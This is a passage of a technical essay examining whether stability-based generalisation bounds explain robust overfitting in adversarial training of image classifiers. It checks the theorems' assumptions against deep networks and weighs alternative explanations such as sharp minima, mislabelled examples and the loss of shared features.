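| λ | Stability bound | Robust accuracy (%) |
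|---|---|---|
| 0 (weight averaging) | none | 63.17 |
| 0.00001 | 24 | 63.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 63.19 |
| 1 | 0.00024 | 63.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000024 | 62.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000000024 | 63.41 |

Across the eleven positive values of λ that Xiao and colleagues tried, the bound changes by a factor of ten billion, but accuracy hardly changes and shows no trend. It averaged 63.10%, slightly below the 63.17% for plain weight averaging. They acknowledge that λ makes no major difference and say it does not affect stability as long as α ≤ 1/λ. But if αλ follows a fixed schedule, a smaller λ means a larger α, and the bound grows accordingly.

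The runs with the largest values of λ also cannot have followed the algorithm in the theorem. If the inner solutions were exact, the anchor would move by at most L times the sum of the outer step sizes. For L = 1 and λ = 100,000, this limit is about 0.00006 over the whole run, which is far too little to train a network. An accuracy of 63% suggests that the inner solutions were far from exact, even if L is thousands of times larger for a real network.

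A second experiment varied how much of the old anchor the outer step keeps. When it kept none, as in the proximal point method, robust accuracy was 56.9%. Keeping half gave 58.3%, keeping 90% gave 62.6%, and keeping 99.5% gave 63.2%. Xiao and colleagues report that the proximal point method performs about as well as SGD and does not prevent robust overfitting. Averaging over a long stretch of training therefore adds about 6 points, while the penalty that makes the inner problem strongly convex gives no measurable improvement.

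Xiao and colleagues suggest that their theory may also explain weight averaging, as the limit of their method when λ goes to zero. But with αλ fixed, the stability bound goes to infinity in that limit. They count their method's guarantee of uniform stability for non-smooth losses as an advantage over weight averaging, which they say has no such guarantee. In these experiments the guarantee brought no extra robustness. The 2022 analysis applies to averaging, at least for convex losses, but predicts only a constant-factor improvement, which ordinary training would share.

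## Do the theorems apply to deep networks?

Varying λ by ten orders of magnitude greatly changed the stability bound for Moreau envelope-A, but the trained networks were about equally robust. One possible reason is that deep networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind the bound. Violating some assumptions only makes a bound looser, while violating others means that the theorem does not apply.

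### Checking the assumptions

Even a network with two parameters breaks most of the assumptions. Suppose it multiplies its input x by w and then by a, so it predicts awx. For the single example x = y = 1, the squared loss is (aw − 1)².

This loss is not convex, because it is 0 at a = w = 1 and at a = w = −1 but 1 halfway between them. Two training runs, one starting at a = w = 0.1 and the other at a = w = −0.1, move apart even without an attack. The convex theorems, including recent ones such as the 2025 result of Hosseini and colleagues, therefore do not apply to networks.

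The non-convex theorems still need a Lipschitz constant L and a smoothness constant β, and this network has neither. Its gradient has length 2|aw − 1|√(a² + w²), which grows without limit. The curvature of the loss also has no limit, and it can differ greatly between parameters that give identical predictions:

| a | w | Prediction for x = 1 | Largest curvature | Step size above which gradient descent diverges |
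|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 0.01 |

If we ignore biases, multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 also leaves every prediction unchanged.

If the parameters stay in a bounded region, L is finite. The lack of a global constant then doesn't invalidate the bounds, but it can make them extremely loose. Most stability bounds contain L², and in a network that multiplies its input by 18 parameters in turn, each at most 2 in size, the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter can reach 2¹⁷, or about 131,000.

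One could instead estimate L from the gradients seen during training. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) recorded the largest gradient norms over 800,000 iterations of ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at several radii. These measurements cover only those training runs, whereas uniform stability needs an L that holds for every dataset. *PRBench* describes the Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions as validated in earlier work, but it cites stability papers that assume them.

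ReLU units cause a more serious problem for smoothness. The loss (max(0, w) − 1)² has slope 0 just below w = 0 and slope −2 just above it, so no finite β works, even in a bounded region around 0. The theorems of Hardt and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Tian and Mao assume a smooth standard loss, so they do not apply to ReLU networks. Approximate smoothness can account for these jumps by including them in η, but then η is no longer 0 when ε = 0, and the bound no longer explains why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training. Smooth activation functions would solve the problem, but replacing only the ReLU gradient, as Xing and colleagues did, gives updates that are not exact gradients of the loss.

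#### Step sizes

Xiao and colleagues' theorem for the convex case and Wang and colleagues' stability lemmas both require α ≤ 1/β. At the usual starting value of α = 0.1, β would have to be at most 10 everywhere.

The non-convex theorems require αₜ ≤ c/t instead. Rice and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for about 39,000 steps in their main CIFAR-10 run, which satisfies this condition only if c is at least 3,900. With β = L = 1, the exponent κ is then 0.9997. Even if each step used a single example, Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training would be about 1.6 at the end of the run, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

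*PRBench* applies a similar theorem to models that include Wide ResNets and transformers. The theorem requires c to be at most the inverse of a smoothness constant. If that constant is 1, the step sizes over the whole run add up to at most about 12, compared with 4,100 in Rice and colleagues' run. The bound is also too large after a single step, at about 1.4 with the underlying Lipschitz and smoothness constants set to 1 and ε = 8/255.

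#### The worst case over all datasets

*From Approximation to Emergence* calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent". Taking the worst case over all datasets can make ρ useless for networks that fit all their training data, though it does not make a theorem inapplicable.

Suppose one dataset contains a photograph of a cat labelled "truck", and a neighbouring dataset has an ordinary image in its place. A network that memorises the wrong label has low loss on that example, while a network that never saw it has high loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, ρ is then close to 1 however well both networks classify new photographs, and a better proof cannot lower it. This probably applies to the longest adversarial training runs, since some networks in Cheng and colleagues' experiments reached 100% robust training accuracy.

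Average notions of stability avoid this problem because mislabelled cats are rare. Another approach is to bound stability near the dataset at hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, say that analytical stability bounds are vacuous even for small networks. They instead use software to compute a region guaranteed to contain the trained parameters, whichever training example is replaced. They then use this region to bound the change in loss.

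A certificate for one dataset does not bound the expected gap, because other datasets could be less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also consider datasets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and multiply their stability by exp(−ck/√n). Let B be the largest of these discounted values. With probability at least 1 − q, the expected gap is at most

$$B\,\exp\Big(c\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1q}+\frac{c^2}{8}\Big)$$

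For c = 1 and q = 0.05, the extra factor is only 3.9. The method doesn't require convexity, smoothness or a global Lipschitz constant, but the certified region must be bounded. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker demonstrate it on problems as large as fine-tuning the classification layer of a language model. Certifying adversarial training would be harder because the software would also have to bound every perturbed input that the attack might return during training.

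### What is proved for two-layer networks

The theorem of Xing and colleagues for two-layer networks covers a very restricted kind of training. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct output is a linear function of the input plus noise. The network starts with tiny weights, and only its hidden layer is trained, using full-batch gradient descent, exact attacks and noise injection. Under these conditions training is lazy, meaning that each hidden unit barely moves from its starting point, and the network behaves almost like a linear model throughout. The proof transfers the linear model's stability to the network.

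The conditions are far from those in image classification. The product αT must equal log log n, which is 2.4 for 50,000 examples. The width m must be large enough that √m greatly exceeds d log n, where d is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, this means far more than a billion hidden units. Xing and colleagues call the link between stability theory and neural networks an open question. They bound the change in the loss directly because they consider a simple bound on the distance between parameters useless for networks with so many parameters.

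*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks with Smooth Activation* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, NeurIPS 2024) assumes much less. Its networks classify inputs of length at most C into two classes. The data distribution and starting weights can be arbitrary, and so can the set of allowed perturbations, as long as the perturbed inputs also have length at most C. Training changes only the hidden layer, with each output weight fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The loss is logistic, and the activation function has slope at most 1 and smoothness constant H, which excludes ReLU.

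Their main observation is that the adversarial loss h of a wide network is almost convex. When the weights of a hidden unit change by Δw, its output differs from its linear approximation by at most (H/2)(Δwᵀx)². The output layer multiplies this error by 1/√m. Adding up the errors of all the units gives

$$h(\theta_2)\ge h(\theta_1)+\langle\nabla h(\theta_1),\theta_2-\theta_1\rangle-\frac{HC^2}{2\sqrt m}\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2$$

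For a convex loss, the last term would be zero. The inequality still holds under attack because, at θ₂, the worst input for θ₂ has at least as high a loss as the worst input for θ₁.

A step on shared data can therefore increase the distance between two runs only slightly. If m ≥ H²C⁴α²(T + 1)², these steps together multiply the distance by less than a constant factor over the whole run, and the √T bound for convex losses still applies. The table compares the orders of the resulting bounds, with H = C = L = 1. In the bound from Xing and colleagues, P is the probability that a gradient jump occurs despite the injected noise.

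| Result | Main limits | Bound on |  Order for exact attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, with noise | αT = log log n, √m far above d log n | change in loss | (√P + 1/√n)α√T + (1/n + P)αT |
| Zhang and colleagues | m ≥ α²T² | distance between parameters | α√T + αT/n |
| Zhang and colleagues, Moreau envelope | m ≥ α²T², exact inner solutions | distance between parameters | αT/n |

With α = 0.01 and T = 1,000, about 100 hidden units are enough. But αT was 4,100 in the main run of Rice and colleagues, which would require about 17 million. Both figures assume inputs of length at most 1. Unscaled CIFAR-10 images can have length 55, which multiplies the required width by about nine million.

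The constants also matter. In the example with 1,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues' proof gives δ ≤ 2.8 for 100 hidden units and δ ≤ 1.0 for unlimited width, neither of which is a useful guarantee.

For an inexact attack, their bound adds a term of order √(ταT), where τ is the amount by which the attack's loss falls short of the maximum. τ is a more natural measure than the attack error Δ of Xing and colleagues, which is the distance to a worst input. An attack that reaches almost the maximum loss at an input far from any worst input has a small τ but a large Δ.

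#### From stability to robust test loss

The usual argument bounds the gap by Lδ. Zhang and colleagues improve on this with a property of the logistic loss, whose slope is never larger than the loss itself. In expectation, their result is

$$R_D\le\frac{R_S}{1-C\delta}$$

whenever Cδ < 1. With Cδ = 0.1 and a training risk of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.006, whereas the usual argument gives 0.1. The inequality also works in reverse. If the population risk of such a network is five times its training risk, Cδ must be at least 0.8. A large robust generalisation gap at low training loss therefore does imply instability here, at least for some pair of datasets.

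For step sizes of order 1/(C²√T), a width of order T or more and at most about n² steps, Zhang and colleagues show that the best model reached during training has an expected population risk of at most

$$1.1\,R_D(\theta)+O\Big(\frac{C^2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2+1}{\sqrt T}\Big)$$

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ can be any other parameters. If a nearly perfect robust network lies within a fixed distance of the start, n² steps give a robust test loss of order 1/n. For 50,000 examples, the required width is then of order 2.5 billion. The guarantee concerns the best model along the way instead of the last one, so using it requires some form of early stopping.

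Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis goes beyond lazy training. Their width condition supports this by allowing the weights of a typical hidden unit to move by up to about 1/(HC), which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. But the favourable case assumes that a robust network exists at a fixed total distance from the starting weights, so in a very wide network each unit moves very little, as in lazy training. They cite a 2022 proof that adversarial robustness conflicts with lazy training, so the favourable case may not be achievable from a random start. They suggest starting from a pre-trained model.

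Their Moreau-smoothed variant takes gradient steps on the envelope of the adversarial training risk. The inner problem is strongly convex if the penalty λ exceeds HC²/√m, which is easy to satisfy for a wide network. With exact inner solutions and α ≤ 1/λ, the α√T term disappears, which gives a better bound on the generalisation gap. Unlike the non-convex theorem for Moreau envelope-A, this result allows a constant step size. However, each outer step requires solving a complete adversarial training problem, and the final guarantee on robust test loss has the same form and rate as without smoothing.

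Neither analysis covers a network with several trained layers. Zhang and colleagues leave deep networks and non-smooth activation functions to future work.

### Has anyone measured the instability directly?

Hardt and colleagues tracked the distance between pairs of networks in ordinary training, but nobody appears to have published the same experiment for adversarial training. Xing and colleagues measure stability in deep networks by the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and robust accuracy on the test set.

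By the swap proof, the expected generalisation gap equals how much, on average, including an example in the training set improves performance on that example. In the ℓ∞ experiment of Cheng and colleagues, standard adversarial training had a gap of 51 percentage points, so including an image raised the network's chance of classifying it correctly under attack by about 51 points on average. Adversarial training is therefore clearly unstable in this average sense, but how one image makes so much difference is an open question.

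Privacy research has similar findings. A membership inference attack tries to guess whether an example was in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that models from all six robust training methods it tested were more vulnerable to such attacks than ordinarily trained models. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) attributes this to robust training fixing the prediction in a whole region around each training point, which gives each point more influence on the model. But the attacks exploit differences in how the model behaves on training examples and on other examples, so their success partly reflects the generalisation gap.

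Measuring the influence of particular training examples takes a lot of computation. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) concludes that removing one example at a time and retraining cannot give statistically significant results with a feasible amount of computation, even on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. The distance between the parameters of two training runs is easier to measure, since it does not require identifying which test image each training image affects.

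An adversarial version of Hardt and colleagues' experiment could work as follows:

1. Train pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differ in one image, at several radii including ε = 0.
2. Train control pairs on identical datasets, because small rounding differences in the hardware can also separate two runs.
3. At regular intervals, record the distance between the parameters, between the perturbed inputs and between the predictions.
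4. Compare how much the distance grows per step when the runs are close together and when they are far apart.

The last comparison would help distinguish the fixed push of αη in Xiao and colleagues' analysis from the push proportional to distance in Tian and Mao's. The recordings would also show whether the runs separate faster after the first drop in α, when robust test accuracy starts to fall. The bounds allow less growth per step after that drop, so faster separation would need a cause that the bounds leave out.

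### Sharp minima

A minimum is sharp if small changes in the parameters raise the loss a lot. The test loss has a slightly different shape from the training loss, so parameters at a sharp minimum of the training loss may have a much higher test loss. On this explanation, long adversarial training ends in sharper minima. Wei and colleagues list methods that favour flat minima among the known remedies for robust overfitting.

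The weight-noise experiment of Xing and colleagues also fits this explanation. Averaging the loss over small Gaussian noise of standard deviation ξ in each parameter adds about ξ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Training with noise therefore penalises sharp minima, whether or not it also avoids gradient jumps. Xing and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

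Stability theory can accommodate part of the sharp-minima account. At a given step size, SGD is more likely to drive two runs apart where the loss is sharply curved. Exact minimisers, however, are more stable when the curvature is greater. Replacing one example can move the minimiser by up to 2L/(λn), where λ is the strong convexity constant, so the minimiser can move further when the loss is flatter. An experiment that increased flatness and improved robustness, but left pairs of runs as far apart as before, would support the sharp-minima account over argument stability.

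Sharpness and parameter distance both depend on the scale of the parameters. In the two-parameter network, rescaling the parameters changed the curvature without changing any prediction. Neither measure can explain test robustness unless the explanation also takes such rescaling into account.

### Hard and mislabelled examples

Another explanation is that a minority of training images are responsible. A network can fit an unusual or mislabelled image only by memorising it, and adversarial training forces it to memorise a ball of inputs around the image. If the image resembles another class, that ball contains inputs that the network should assign to the other class.

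The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an experiment that compares training images by self-influence, a measure of how unusual they are. Images that ordinary networks classified correctly but adversarially trained networks got wrong had higher self-influence than the training set as a whole. Adversarial training thus fails to fit many of the images that a network has to memorise. If training continues until robust training accuracy approaches 100%, the network has to fit these images too, which would explain why the damage appears late in training.

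According to the same survey, memorising benign atypical images improves accuracy on unperturbed images and hardly affects robustness, while memorising harmful ones reduces accuracy on typical images. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that the harmful images share features with a wrong class, and that Benign Adversarial Training reduces their influence while still learning from the benign ones. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) classifies more than 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100, and more than half of those in Tiny ImageNet, as atypical.

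*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical model in which the useful signal in a hard example is weaker than ε, so an attack can reverse it. In this model, adding hard training examples raises standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues saw a similar rise in standard accuracy and fall in robust accuracy on three of their four datasets.

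How hard an image is to learn depends on the attack. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines an image's difficulty by its average loss over training. The difficulty ranking changed much more between types of perturbation than between network architectures or training lengths. Removing images that are hard for an ordinary network may therefore miss many that are hard under attack.

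This explanation is largely compatible with stability. An image is memorised if including it in the training set greatly lowers its own loss, and average stability measures this effect. The explanation also fits the account of Xing and colleagues, because fitting an image closely is one of their two sources of gradient jumps. But it predicts that removing harmful images, or giving them less weight, should reduce robust overfitting at the same ε, α and T, and a uniform stability bound would not reflect this because it does not depend on the particular images. The data-dependent bounds of Wang and colleagues could change, because they depend on the gradient noise and the population risk.

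### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that late in adversarial training, networks stop using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". When the label is "automobile", any score the wheels add to "truck" increases the loss. Early in training this hardly matters, because wheels also help to rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only automobiles have. It then has less evidence to use when an attack alters a new image.

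To test this, they calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributes to a class's score on attacked test images, then compared these profiles between classes. In a PreActResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes increased from epoch 70 to epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked. The overlap had fallen substantially by the end of training. In some images that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack, the last checkpoint focused on a smaller part of the object, such as a car's roof instead of the whole car.

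The strongest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a second network supplies labels that spread some probability over related classes, so training no longer penalises every shared feature. With distillation, the overlap between classes was about the same at the best and last checkpoints. Wei and colleagues also cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with soft labels.

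Stability bounds do not predict this effect of the labels. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, and its length is at most √2 for both kinds of label. Soft labels therefore hardly change the worst-case L, and they do not change n, ε, α or T. Actual stability could still improve, because a network can match a soft label with moderate scores, whereas training on a one-hot label keeps pushing the scores further apart. Measuring the distance between pairs of runs for each kind of label would show whether stability improves.

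The evidence does not establish that losing shared features causes robust overfitting. Soft labels also discourage memorising wrong labels, so the distillation result fits the hard-example explanation too. The steady accuracy on unperturbed images favours the view in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that memorised noise causes the overfitting, although shared features might matter only when an attack has weakened the others. Training with one-hot labels while preventing the overlap between classes from falling would test the shared-feature explanation directly. If robust test accuracy still declined, the loss of shared features could not be the main cause.
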